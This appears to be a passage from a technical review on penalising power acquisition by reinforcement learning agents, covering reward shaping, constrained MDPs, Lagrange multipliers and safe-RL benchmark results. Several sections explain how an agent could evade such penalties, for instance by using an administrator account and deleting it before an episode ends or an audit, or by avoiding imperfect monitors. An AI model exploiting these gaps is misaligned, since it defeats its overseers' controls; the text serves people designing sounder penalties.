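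But an agent that expects to need the power again now has a reason to keep it, just as a tenant who must pay a non-refundable fee for every copy of a key will keep the first copy. Attainable utility preservation penalises changes in how well an agent could achieve a set of goals. Its absolute-value form gives the agent a further reason to keep power, because it penalises losses in this ability as well as gains.

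### Episodes that end

The proof requires the final term, γᵀΦ(s_T), to vanish, but it may not vanish in an episode that stops after N steps. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has no reward and a potential of 1,000. Without shaping, the agent should choose the first. With shaping, entering the first is worth 100 + 10γ and entering the second is worth 1,000γ, so the agent prefers the second whenever γ is above about 0.1.

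When the potential is −βP(s), the leftover term is −βγᴺP(s_N), a penalty on the power the agent has at the end of the episode. An agent can avoid it by giving the power up before then. Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and β is 1,000. An agent that acquires power at the first step and keeps it to the end loses 366. If it gives the power up at the last step, it loses nothing and keeps a gain of about 6.2. For example, a software agent could use an administrator account for nearly the whole job and delete it before the job ends.

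Some power is impossible to give up, such as knowledge of a password that nobody can change. The leftover penalty can then deter acquisition, but its effect fades quickly as episodes get longer. In the running example, β has to exceed about 17 to deter acquisition in a 100-step episode and about 230,000 in a 1,000-step one. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that, for any bounded potential, there is an episode length beyond which the leftover cannot change the best policy. That length depends on how much better the best policy is than the second best. The paper's aim was to show that shaping is harmless, but the result also means that if the best policy without the penalty acquires power, this kind of penalty cannot deter it in long enough episodes.

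Grześ recommends setting the potential to zero in the state where the episode ends. For a penalty on power, this cancels the whole penalty at the last step, even if the agent keeps the power. Grześ treats any penalty that would otherwise remain as an error, and a correct implementation of shaping removes it, but it is the only part that could have deterred the agent.

Penalizing only the final state can make sense for other kinds of harm. *All's Well That Ends Well* (2022) proposes a side-effect penalty based on the distance between states, and proves that the size of the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. In grid-world tests, the penalty prevented side effects while letting agents complete their tasks. If an agent moves a vase and puts it back, nobody is worse off. Temporary power is different, because the agent can use it to make lasting changes before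 giving it up.

### Potentials that depend on time or on the action

Developers may want to change β during training. Bahrpeyma describes a 2012 extension of the theorem to potentials that vary over time. The sum still telescopes if the formula uses each state's potential at the time the agent leaves or arrives. In the running example, if β rises from 10 to 1,000 while the agent has the power, the agent is penalized by the difference at that step. The total remains zero, so raising β partway through does not deter acquisition either.

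If the developers mistakenly apply the current β to both halves of the formula, the agent has a reason to acquire power early, before the penalty goes up. An agent that acquires power while β is 10 loses about 10, and if it gives the power up after β has risen to 1,000, it gets 1,000 back. This reasoning applies only when β changes within an episode, or in a task without episodes. Bahrpeyma warns of a related mismatch in training algorithms that store and reuse past steps, where updating only the arrival half of a stored reward stops the terms from telescoping.

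A potential can also depend on the action, so that Φ(s, a) is high for, say, creating an account. The leftover at each decision is then −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions. To recover the original best policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions. If it doesn't, the potential works like a one-off penalty on the action, which is what the designers of a power penalty want.

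One published method learned an action-dependent potential from arbitrary advice while the agent was training. Its inventors claimed that the best policy would stay the same if the potential started at zero. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that the best policy can change, because the potential does not stay at zero. The original experiments had not revealed the problem because they did not test whether bad advice could lead the agent to a worse policy. Behboudian and colleagues corrected the method, but the corrected version no longer sped up learning. Their alternative lets advice influence the agent early in training and then reduces that influence to zero. A penalty on power that fades out in the same way would also leave the final objective unchanged, however strict it was at the start.

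Other methods preserve the best policy by design for almost any extra reward. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) addresses exploration bonuses, which can distract an agent from its task. Its conversion gives the agent the bonuses during an episode, then subtracts them all at the last step, scaled up to offset discounting. If developers applied the same conversion to a penalty on power, the last step would add the penalties back, scaled up in the same way, and the best policy would not change.

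### Unchanged optimum, changed learning

A term that leaves the best policy unchanged can still affect what an agent learns. Wiewiora (2003) proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that adding a potential-based reward has the same effect, for several learning algorithms, as changing the agent's initial estimates of how valuable its actions are. The fully refunded penalty therefore amounts to a low initial estimate of the value of powerful states. An agent that starts with this estimate may avoid power for a while, and may keep avoiding it if it explores too little to correct the estimate. For training methods that adjust the policy directly, Canonaco and colleagues show that shaping is equivalent to subtracting a baseline, a standard way to make training less noisy without changing its objective.

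These effects can be large. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of converting an exploration bonus so that, in theory, it leaves the best policy unchanged. On the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, none of the earlier conversions did better than the unconverted bonus. So if a trained agent avoids power under a refunded penalty, it may do so only because its learning is incomplete, in which case developers should expect further training to weaken its restraint.

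### A test for a proposed penalty

Developers can check a penalty before training by comparing pairs of runs that start in the same state and end in the same state after the same number of steps. In one run, the agent gains power and later gives it up. In the other, it never has that power. If the discounted penalties add up to the same total in both runs of every such pair, the penalty is only a boundary term, which depends on where the agent starts and ends. If the total is larger when the agent has power in between, the penalty accumulates.

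The table shows this for the running example, with β = 20 and γ = 0.99. Without a penalty, keeping the power forever is worth 9.9 and keeping it for 20 steps is worth 1.8.

| Form of penalty | Total penalty if the agent keeps the power | Total penalty if it gives the power up after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Refund with discount correction, no fixed end | 0 | 0 |
| Same, in a 100-step episode with the leftover term | 7.3 | 0 |
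| Refund without discount correction | 20 | 3.6 |
| No refund | 20 | 20 |
| Holding penalty of 0.2 per step | 19.8 | 3.6 |

The penalties in the first two rows fail the test because an agent that gives up the power in time has a net penalty of zero, however large β is. The penalties in the other three rows accumulate, so a large enough β or holding penalty will deter the agent.

Passing the test doesn't show that a penalty is large enough. With no refund and β at 5, the penalty accumulates, but acquiring the power permanently is still worth 4.9. Forbes and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that extra rewards without the potential-based form can also preserve the best policy, provided they never change which action is best. Their method adjusts the extra reward whenever it would change the agent's choice. Applied to a penalty on power, it would shrink the penalty whenever the penalty would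 otherwise stop the agent from acquiring power.

The same test applies to penalties based on audits. If developers compare an agent's access rights before and after each job and penalise any increase, the penalty is a boundary term, and the agent can avoid it by giving up the extra access before the audit. If they instead penalise every hour of elevated access in the system log, the penalty accumulates, and giving up the access at the end of the job does not cancel it.

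## Constraints and the size of penalty they require

A penalty that accumulates still has to be large enough, and developers need to know roughly how much the agent values power to choose its size. They could instead set a limit on how often the agent may acquire power and let an algorithm work out the penalty. The theory of constrained MDPs covers this approach and gives an upper bound on the penalty the algorithm will need.

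### From a limit to a penalty

A constrained MDP has several reward functions, as *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) explains: one sets the objective, and the others restrict what policies can do. One restriction is enough here. At each step the agent incurs a cost c, such as 1 for creating an administrator account and 0 for anything else. Developers set a limit b on the expected total cost:

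maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ b

V_r(π) is the expected return of policy π, and V_c(π) is its expected total cost, usually discounted with the same gamma as the rewards. The cost only determines which policies the agent may use and doesn't reduce the return.

The Lagrangian turns the limit back into a penalty:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ[V_c(π) − b]

The multiplier λ converts units of cost into units of reward. For a fixed λ, the term λb is the same for every policy, so maximising L amounts to solving an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc at each step. The multiplier therefore acts as a per-step penalty on cost. If each acquisition has a cost of 1, λ is the one-off penalty from the running example.

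Suppose the agent in that example can acquire the power only at the first step, and developers allow this in at most 5% of episodes. If it acquires the power with probability p, its expected return is 100 + 9.9p and its expected cost is p. Within the limit, it maximizes its expected return by acquiring the power in exactly 5% of episodes, which gives 100.495.

If the agent could choose when to act, a discounted limit would be much weaker than it looks, because later acquisitions would count for less. An agent that always waited 299 steps before acquiring the power would have an expected discounted count just under 0.05, so it would meet the limit while acquiring the power in every episode. Developers who want to limit acquisitions to 5% of episodes have to count them without discounting.

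### Why a suitable multiplier exists

For any λ ≥ 0, the highest attainable value of L is at least the best return within the limit, because the bracketed term doesn't lower L for a policy that meets the limit. Each λ therefore gives an upper bound on that return, and the dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound. If the lowest bound is still above the best return within the limit, no λ makes the penalty fully equivalent to the limit.

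One might expect a gap, since an agent's return can depend on its action probabilities in complicated ways. The difficulty disappears when policies are described by their occupancy measures, which record how often, with discounting, a policy visits each state and takes each action there:

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γᵗ P(s_t = s, a_t = a)

The return is the average of r weighted by ρ, divided by 1 − γ, and the total cost is the same with c in place of r. Both are linear in ρ. The conditions an occupancy measure must satisfy are also linear, because the discounted visits to a state must equal the chance of starting there plus γ times the flow into it. A constrained MDP with finitely many states and actions is therefore a linear program. Altman showed in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* that such programs have no duality gap under appropriate conditions.

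Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved a version for continuous states and actions. They looked at how the best attainable return changes with the limit. If the occupancy measures of the best policies for two different limits are mixed in any proportion, some policy has exactly that mixed measure, and its return and cost are the same mixture of the original policies' returns and costs. A graph of the best return against the limit therefore never dips below a straight line between two of its points. At any limit in between, some straight line touches the graph from above, and the slope of that line is the multiplier. In the running example, the graph is a straight line rising from 100 at a limit of 0 to 109.9 at a limit of 1, so the multiplier is 9.9, the same as the break-even penalty.

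The theorem also assumes that some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). Without this assumption, the only touching line might be vertical, which would mean an infinite multiplier. A policy that never acquires power satisfies the condition for any limit above zero.

A neural network can represent only some of the policies covered by the theorem. Paternain and colleagues show that if the network can match any policy's action probabilities to within ε, the occupancy measures of the policy and its approximation differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). If ε is 0.001, this bound is 0.1 when γ is 0.99 and 1 when γ is 0.999. The largest possible difference is 2. The guarantee therefore requires a more precise network as the horizon grows.

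### How large the multiplier can get

The strictly safe policy also provides a bound on the multiplier. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods*, give a short proof. Let V* be the best return within the limit and λ* the optimal multiplier. Because there is no duality gap, the highest value of L at λ* is V*, so no policy can have a higher one. If a safe policy stays below the limit by an amount ξ, called its slack, then

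V* ≥ V_r(safe) + λ*ξ, and therefore λ* ≤ [V* − V_r(safe)]/ξ

The multiplier is at most the return lost by moving to the safe policy, divided by that policy's slack. In the running example, never acquiring the power loses 0.495 of return and has a slack of 0.05, which gives exactly 9.9.

The bound can be much too high if developers know only a poor safe policy. If the only safe policy they know is to shut down at once, for a return of 0, the bound is about 2,010. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, tested a similar bound on two simulated tasks. In the first, an algorithm chose among ready-made controllers for a drone, with a limit on how far the drone overshot its target height. In the second, it chose among controllers for a building's heating and cooling, with a limit on discomfort. The bounds were 15 and 9, while the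 actual multipliers were 1.16 and 0.31. Each choice lasted a whole episode, so the tests involved no long-horizon planning.

The effect of the horizon depends on what the cost counts. A longer horizon can raise the return lost by playing safe, but when the cost counts one-off events, the slack cannot exceed the permitted share of episodes. The multiplier in the running example therefore rises with γ exactly as the break-even one-off penalty does. *Provably Efficient Safe Exploration via Primal-Dual Policy Optimization* (2020) gives the corresponding result for episodes of fixed length, where the number of steps takes the place of 1/(1 − γ).

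When the cost accrues at every step, the bound doesn't depend on the horizon. Suppose the agent incurs a cost of 1 for each step on which it has the power, and developers limit this to 5% of discounted time, which is 5 steps out of 100 at a gamma of 0.99. Never acquiring the power leaves a slack of 5 and loses 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the bound is 0.5 / 5 = 0.1. At a gamma of 0.999, both the loss and the slack are ten times larger, so the bound is still 0.1, which equals the break-even holding penalty. The advantage of a constraint is that an algorithm can find the right penalty by adjusting λ, so nobody has to calculate it.

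This adjustment also helps when monitoring is imperfect. Suppose monitors catch only half of all acquisitions, at random. A fixed penalty of 15 then averages 7.5 per acquisition, which is less than the gain of 9.9, so the agent always acquires the power. Under a 5% limit on *detected* acquisitions, the multiplier rises to 19.8 and the true rate is 10%, which is twice what the developers wanted but far below 100%. But if the agent can learn to avoid detection, limiting the detected rate no longer limits the true rate.

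The multiplier usually depends on how strict the limit is. In Pandit and colleagues' drone task, tightening the permitted average overshoot from 2 cm to 0.5 cm raised the multiplier from 0.11 to 6.04. The running example is unusual because every acquisition is worth the same, so the agent loses another 9.9 for each one the developers rule out.

### Penalising only the excess

Even the exact multiplier may not produce the policy the developers want. A penalty of λ on every acquisition is an ordinary one-off penalty, so the agent in the running example does best by always acquiring the power if λ is below 9.9 and never acquiring it if λ is above 9.9. At exactly 9.9, every acquisition rate gives the same return, so the agent has no reason to prefer 5%. The constrained solution requires the agent to randomise, but an ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy.

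A fixed penalty does better when episodes differ. Suppose power is worth 50 in 5% of episodes and 5 in the rest, and the agent can tell them apart. With any penalty between 5 and 50, the agent then acquires power in exactly that 5%. It gains the most from power in those episodes, but they may not be the ones in which its developers would approve of it acquiring power.

To make the agent stop at the limit when all episodes are alike, developers can penalise only the excess:

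V_r(π) − κ × max{0, V_c(π) − b}

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, prove a standard exact-penalty theorem for convex problems, which covers constrained MDPs once they are written in occupancy measures. If the weight κ is above λ*, the best policies under this penalty are exactly the solutions of the constrained problem. A policy over the limit scores less with weight κ than with the smaller λ*, where its score would equal its value of L. No policy's value of L exceeds V*, so every policy over the limit scores below V*. Policies within the limit keep their ordinary returns, so the best of them has the highest score overall.

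The table compares the two kinds of penalty in the running example.

| Weight | Penalty on every acquisition | Penalty only on the excess over 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Always acquires | Always acquires |
| 9.9 | Any rate is equally good | Any rate from 5% to 100% is equally good |
| 10 | Never acquires | Acquires in 5% of episodes |
| 1,000 | Never acquires | Acquires in 5% of episodes |

Developers no longer need an exact weight, only one above 9.9. Pandit and colleagues observed a similar threshold in practice. Their algorithm set its own penalty weight, up to a cap. With a cap of 0.1, below the true multiplier, discomfort in the building stayed near 29 units a day against a limit of 10. With caps of 5 and 10, it settled very close to the limit. A cap of 100 also kept it there but slightly increased energy use, because the algorithm explored more.

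The drawback of the excess penalty is that it depends on the policy's average cost over many episodes, so it isn't a per-step penalty. Developers can't tell from a single acquisition whether the average is above 5%. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, prove that a broader class of problems, which includes constrained MDPs, cannot be expressed with a fixed reward for each state and action. If developers apply the formula to each episode separately, an acquisition has a cost of 1, which exceeds the 5% limit by 0.95. The penalty is then 0.95κ per acquisition, and the agent again acquires power either always or never, with the switch at a κ of about 10.4. Pandit and colleagues likewise warn that clipping the cost of each choice imposes a different and more pessimistic constraint.

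### A problem that no fixed weights solve

Fixed weights can fail in a less artificial setting when there are two limits. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions, R₁ and R₂, from a base, R₀. The agent must go to one of the regions when it is at the base, and can stay or return to the base when it is in a region. It has to spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Choosing each available action with probability 1/2 solves the problem, since the agent then spends a third of its time in each of the three places.

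If the agent receives a reward of 1 at the base, λ₁ in R₁ and λ₂ in R₂, no choice of weights makes the right policy better than all the wrong ones. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to the base at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for at least one region. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the agent stays in the corresponding region forever. If both weights equal 1, every policy earns the same reward.

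This is compatible with a zero duality gap. The optimal multipliers are both 1, and they give the correct optimal value. But many of the policies that maximise the Lagrangian at those multipliers break the limits, and we can't tell which ones from the multipliers alone.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues address this by making the multipliers part of the state. During training, the agent learns what to do for each possible value of the multipliers. During use, a simple rule raises a region's multiplier when the agent has spent too little time there and lowers it when the agent has spent more than enough. The multiplier thus tracks the accumulated shortfall, and the agent switches behaviour as it rises and falls. If a strictly feasible policy exists and the measurements are unbiased, the long-run averages meet the requirements with probability 1, and the return comes close to the optimum. In a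 larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met their requirements.

The same rule produces the 5% rate in the running example. λ starts at 0, and after each episode it rises by 0.95 if the agent acquired the power and falls by 0.05 if it didn't. The agent acquires the power in the first 11 episodes, which raises λ to 10.45. It then abstains until λ falls below 9.9, and from then on it acquires the power once in every 20 episodes. Starting λ above 9.9 avoids the initial run of acquisitions. The rule has to keep operating for as long as the agent is in use, because if λ is frozen, the agent will go back to acquiring the power either in every episode or in none.

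Many training methods adjust multipliers during training. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, point out that the usual guarantees for these methods cover a mixture that picks at random from all the policies produced along the way, and that a single pick may badly exceed the limit. Suppose training produces 20 policies, of which 19 never acquire power and one always does. The mixture meets a 5% limit, but developers who pick one policy at random and deploy it permanently have a 1 in 20 chance of releasing a system that acquires power in every episode. Lu and colleagues note that people usually deploy the final policy, for which the guarantee doesn't hold, so they add a squared penalty on violations that makes the final policy converge. In the running example, a squared term around the limit breaks the tie at a multiplier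 of 9.9 and makes 5% the only best rate.

### Uncertain transition probabilities

Zero duality gap also depends on knowing the environment, or at least on there being a single environment to learn. Developers may not know, for instance, how often an attempt to take over an account would succeed outside the training sandbox. To be cautious, they can require the limit to hold in the worst case over a range of transition probabilities. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) show in *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* that the duality gap can then be nonzero.

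Their example has two states. In its home state, the agent earns 1 per step. In the other state, it performs a duty, earns nothing, and then always returns home. The probability that an attempt to leave home succeeds could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The worst case for the duty is 25%, and the worst case for the reward is 75%. Because these worst cases use different transition probabilities, a single occupancy measure no longer gives both results, and the mixing argument fails.

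The paper's example of the gap uses a requirement that no policy can meet, but its formulas also give a gap for feasible requirements. With gamma at 0.5 and a required discounted duty of 0.1, the best policy tries to leave home about 42% of the time and has a worst-case return of 1.727, while the lowest upper bound from any multiplier is 1.755. The graph of best return against the requirement now lies below the straight line joining its ends, so a fixed weight makes the agent either always try to leave or never try.

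An excess penalty still works here, but the multiplier is no longer a safe guide to how large it must be. The dual problem gives a multiplier of about 2.45. At a weight of 2.5, an agent that ignores the duty scores 2 − 0.25 = 1.75, which beats the 1.727 of the policy the developers want. The weight has to exceed about 2.73 to prevent this. The difference is small in this example, but an algorithm that searched only for the multiplier would settle on too low a weight. Ma and colleagues add that methods that adjust multipliers during training may still succeed despite a duality gap, and that other work restores duality by considering a different set of policies.

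### Outright bans and rare catastrophes

Developers who want no acquisitions at all can set the limit to zero. The expected count of acquisitions is zero only if the agent never acquires power, and in the running example a fixed penalty above 9.9 produces the same behaviour. The bound from the safe policy doesn't apply here, because no policy can have an expected count below zero. However, *Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves that, for control systems that must stay out of a set of failure states, any large enough penalty makes the optimal controllers safe and as good as any other safe controller. So for a ban, LeCun's simple terms in the objective can be enough in principle, and more elaborate methods are mainly useful when some acquisition is legitimate.

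How large a penalty must be depends on how soon it follows the act. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) treats unsafe states as permanent, with a reward of −C at every later step, and derives how large C must be for safe actions to have higher value. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, gamma is 0.99, and an agent can keep earning the maximum reward after an unsafe action until it reaches the unsafe state. If that takes 100 steps, a C of about 1.7 guarantees safety. If it takes 500 steps, C has to be about 151. Developers who penalise the harm done with power, rather than its acquisition, may therefore need a far larger penalty.

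The required penalty is larger still when an action only makes a bad outcome more likely. *ROSARL* (2023) looks for the smallest penalty that makes the optimal policy minimise the probability of reaching an unsafe state, since an agent may be unable to rule one out. That penalty depends on the environment's size, meaning how long it takes to get around, and on its controllability, which is roughly how much the agent's choices change the risk. In the running example, if acquiring the power raises the chance of an immediate disaster by only 1 percentage point, the penalty on the disaster has to exceed 990 to offset a gain of 9.9.

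Limits above zero raise a different problem, because they restrict only the *expected* cost. Suppose the cost is the number of computers an agent takes over, with a limit of 0.05 per episode. An agent meets this limit if it takes one computer in 5% of episodes, or if it takes 1,000 computers in one episode out of 20,000. Even if taking 1,000 computers is a catastrophe, the limit permits it as long as it is rare enough. Averaging also allows good behaviour in some episodes to offset bad behaviour in others. Pandit and colleagues note that costs that alternate between just above and just below a limit can meet it on average while exceeding it half the time.

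Ma and colleagues mention two kinds of limit on the tail of the cost distribution. A quantile limit restricts the cost that an agent exceeds in, say, 1% of episodes, so it would miss the takeover of 1,000 computers, which happens in only 0.005% of them. A limit on conditional value at risk (CVaR) restricts the average cost over the worst 1% of episodes. That average is 1 computer for the agent that often takes one and 5 for the agent that rarely takes 1,000. A limit of 2 would therefore allow the frequent small acquisitions and forbid the rare large one.

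## Fixed and adaptive penalties in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

A suitable multiplier exists under the conditions of the last section, but training still has to find it and then produce a policy that responds to it. Researchers have mostly tested this on simulated robots.

### What the benchmarks measure

Many of the tests come from Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, or from its successor, *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). In the navigation tasks, a robot earns reward for reaching a goal, pushing a box to a goal, pressing buttons or driving in a circle. It incurs a cost when it enters a hazardous area, hits a vase or touches a moving obstacle. In the velocity tasks, a walking or swimming robot earns more reward by moving faster but incurs a cost for going too fast.

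*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) explains that Safety Gym places hazards at random in each 1,000-step episode, often between the robot and its goal. The safest route is therefore rarely the quickest. The usual limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this limit allows the robot to be in violation for an average of 2.5% of its steps.

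Robots trained without any constraint exceed this limit. Ji and colleagues trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured costs of 1.3 to 33 times the limit on 20 navigation tasks and 7 to 38 times on six velocity tasks.

### Fixed weights against an adaptive one

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) includes an early comparison of fixed and adaptive penalties. Its experiments trained six simulated robots to move while limiting average torque (the turning force at the joints) to 25%, to avoid wearing out their motors. At each step, the robot's reward fell by a weight times the torque it used. Some robots trained with a fixed weight, and others with the adaptive method, RCPO, which starts the weight at 0, raises it slowly while average torque is above the limit and lowers it when torque is below.

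The table gives average torque and then reward for each robot.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Adaptive weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%, 94 | 32.8%, 17 | 2.4%, 12 | 24.0%, 73 |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8%, 2,990 | 13.9%, −0.4 | 13.9%, −2.4 | 26.7%, 1,547 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%, 617 | 28.5%, 1,152 | 30.5%, 119 | 24.3%, 606 |
| Ant | 36.7%, 1,313 | 16.6%, 1,012 | 16.7%, 957 | 15.2%, 1,032 |
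| Hopper | 31.5%, 2,611 | 15.7%, 866 | 14.3%, 329 | 26.0%, 1,139 |
| Walker2d | 24.6%, 3,364 | 13.6%, 824 | 17.8%, 266 | 25.2%, 592 |

A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 works tolerably for Ant. The same weight is too small to keep Swimmer under the limit, yet it wipes out HalfCheetah's reward. A weight of 100 gets Swimmer under the limit, but Humanoid stays above it and earns less than a fifth of its unpenalised reward.

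Humanoid used slightly more torque at a weight of 100 than at 0, probably because at least one of those training runs stopped short of the best policy. The objective can't explain the result, because among optimal policies a higher weight never leads to a higher discounted cost. Any policy that gained from extra torque at the higher weight would have gained even more from it at the lower one. Tessler and colleagues suggest a cause like that of Knox and colleagues' parked car: a large penalty outweighs the small rewards of early training, so the robot learns to satisfy the constraint before it can walk.

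The adaptive method did better overall, with some exceptions. It ended slightly above 25% on three of the six robots, which Tessler and colleagues count as "near feasible". On Hopper, they say it is unclear whether the adaptive weight or the fixed weight of 0.1 is better. On Walker2d, the robot met the limit without any penalty, so the adaptive method gave up more than 80% of the reward unnecessarily.

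The comparison is also a little unfair to fixed weights. The only other value Tessler and colleagues tried was 0.00001, which left five of the six robots well over the limit and the sixth, Walker2d, also over it. A weight between 0.00001 and 0.1 might have worked as well for HalfCheetah as the adaptive method did. So the experiment is good evidence that developers can't reuse a weight from one robot on another, but weaker evidence that adaptation beats a carefully tuned fixed weight.

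### Why multipliers overshoot

An adaptive multiplier usually follows a simple rule. After each round of training, it changes in proportion to the violation:

new λ = max{0, λ + K_I × (V_c − b)}

Here V_c is the average cost, b is the limit and K_I sets the speed of adjustment. Suppose the limit is 25, K_I is 0.01, the multiplier λ starts at 0, and the average cost in three successive rounds is 45, 35 and 25. The multiplier rises to 0.2, then to 0.3, and stays there. It is therefore highest just as the violation ends, so it keeps pushing the cost down below the limit. It then falls while the cost is below the limit, and by the time it is low again, the cost may be rising.

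Engineers know this pattern from integral control, in which a controller responds only to the accumulated error. Stooke and colleagues found such oscillations, or a slow recovery from overshooting, in most of the Safety Gym environments they tried. They also point out that the convergence proofs assume the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. Training may therefore pass through many policies that break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

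Their remedy adds two terms:

λ = max{0, K_P × (V_c − b) + K_I × (sum of past violations) + K_D × (latest rise in V_c)}

The proportional term, with weight K_P, responds to the current violation and disappears when the violation does. If K_P is 0.02 in the example above, the multiplier goes to 0.6, then 0.5, then 0.3, so it acts sooner and is already falling as the cost approaches the limit. The derivative term, with weight K_D, responds to rising costs even below the limit. If the cost rises from 10 to 20 and K_D is 0.05, this term adds 0.5 while the proportional term subtracts 0.1, so the robot faces a penalty before it exceeds the limit. The derivative term is zero when costs fall, so it never slows an improvement.

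In Stooke and colleagues' tests, the proportional term removed most of the oscillation while keeping rewards fairly high. A larger integral gain, K_I, also reduced oscillation but lowered rewards because the multiplier swung from one extreme to the other.

They also dealt with the scale of the reward. If developers multiply every reward by 10, the best policy stays the same but the multiplier on the cost has to be 10 times larger, just as the break-even penalty in the running example would rise from 9.9 to 99. When they scaled the rewards in one task up or down by a factor of 10, the original method learned very differently at each scale. Training runs became nearly identical when they weighted the cost by the relative size of the reward and cost gradients, which measure how strongly each influences the policy updates.

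### Reward and cost together

Reward and cost have to be read together, because a low cost means little if the robot has stopped doing its task. On the velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lag, PPO with the simple adaptive multiplier, cut costs by 98% and reward by 45%. Its costs met the limit on five of the six tasks and exceeded it by 11% on the other. These are good results for a penalty, since a robot has to give up some speed to stay within a speed limit.

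The navigation tasks were harder. By Ji and colleagues' figures, PPO-Lag met the limit on 14 of the 20 tasks but kept only about 36% of the unconstrained reward on average. When a car had to press buttons among hazards, PPO-Lag brought the cost to about half the limit but kept 1% of the reward. CPPO-PID, the method with proportional and derivative terms, spent less of its training in serious violation, as Stooke and colleagues would predict, but its final policies met the limit on only nine navigation tasks, and RCPO's met it on seven.

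Some of these differences come from how the algorithms were implemented. On the task of steering a point-shaped robot to a goal, Ji and colleagues' version of PPO-Lag kept 47% of the unconstrained reward and exceeded the limit by 50%. OpenAI's older version of the same algorithm kept 66% and stayed under the limit.

In newer comparisons, the extra terms also help on some tasks and hurt on others. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) tested 12 methods on nine tasks with a limit of 25. CPPO-PID earned far more than PPO-Lag on two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper. But it earned 6.4 when steering the point robot to goals, while PPO-Lag earned 21.8, and both methods were close to or under the limit.

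Results also depend heavily on tuning. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026), the violation rate on a box-pushing task was about 51% with a derivative weight of 1 and 99.8% with a weight of 0.001. *LOCU* (2026) reports that on tasks with several constraints, only a narrow range of settings keeps the costs reasonably steady near their limits.

Several 2026 methods change the penalty in other ways. Belouadah and colleagues add a temporary extra penalty whenever the cost exceeds the limit, and weaken it where a small change in the policy would change the cost a lot. Their method met the limit on all nine tasks and earned the most reward of any method that met the limit on all four navigation tasks, though they used different settings for walking and navigation.

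In *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?*, Cheng, Yuan and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the instability to poor early cost estimates, which make the multiplier inaccurate while the policy keeps choosing actions with high rewards and high costs. They add a squared penalty, as Lu and colleagues do, and use a more flexible policy. Their method met the limits on every task they tried.

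*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses abrupt jumps in the multiplier λ. The Lagrangian is linear in λ, so for a fixed policy the dual problem sets λ to its maximum if the cost is over the limit and to 0 if it is under. The paper's alternative avoids this jump and met the average-cost limit in all six settings tested.

So adaptive penalties can now keep the average cost within a moderate limit fairly reliably, at least on these tasks, but individual episodes can still have very high costs. *Saute RL* (2022) reports that PID-adjusted multipliers reduced the average cost from about 20 to 14 in a test of a car driving to goals. Yet 1% of episodes had costs above 83, compared with 68 without a constraint. The paper's own method, which makes the constraint part of the state the agent observes, reduced the average to 0.2 and the 99th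 percentile to 0, and lost only about 5% of the reward.

### Limits at or near zero

A limit of 25 suits harms that are acceptable in small amounts, such as wear and tear, but a ban on power acquisition requires a limit of zero. A large enough fixed penalty can enforce a ban in theory, but in practice methods that adapt the penalty using a multiplier perform much worse when the limit is zero.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization*, tested this on six tasks in which a robot pushes a box past obstacles. With a cost limit of zero, PPO-Lag and the similar TRPO-Lag completed the task 0% to 11% of the time. Many of these robots were also unsafe. On the hardest task for a car, PPO-Lag succeeded in 1% of episodes and had an average cost of 54, more than twice the usual limit of 25.

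Yang and colleagues' own system relied on a planner for safety. The learned policy picked each target point, and the planner found a collision-free path to it. The system succeeded 55% to 88% of the time, with costs below 0.5. On a real robot arm, it succeeded in eight of ten attempts and TRPO-Lag in none, and neither incurred any cost. But the planner needs the approximate positions of the obstacles, which must be stationary.

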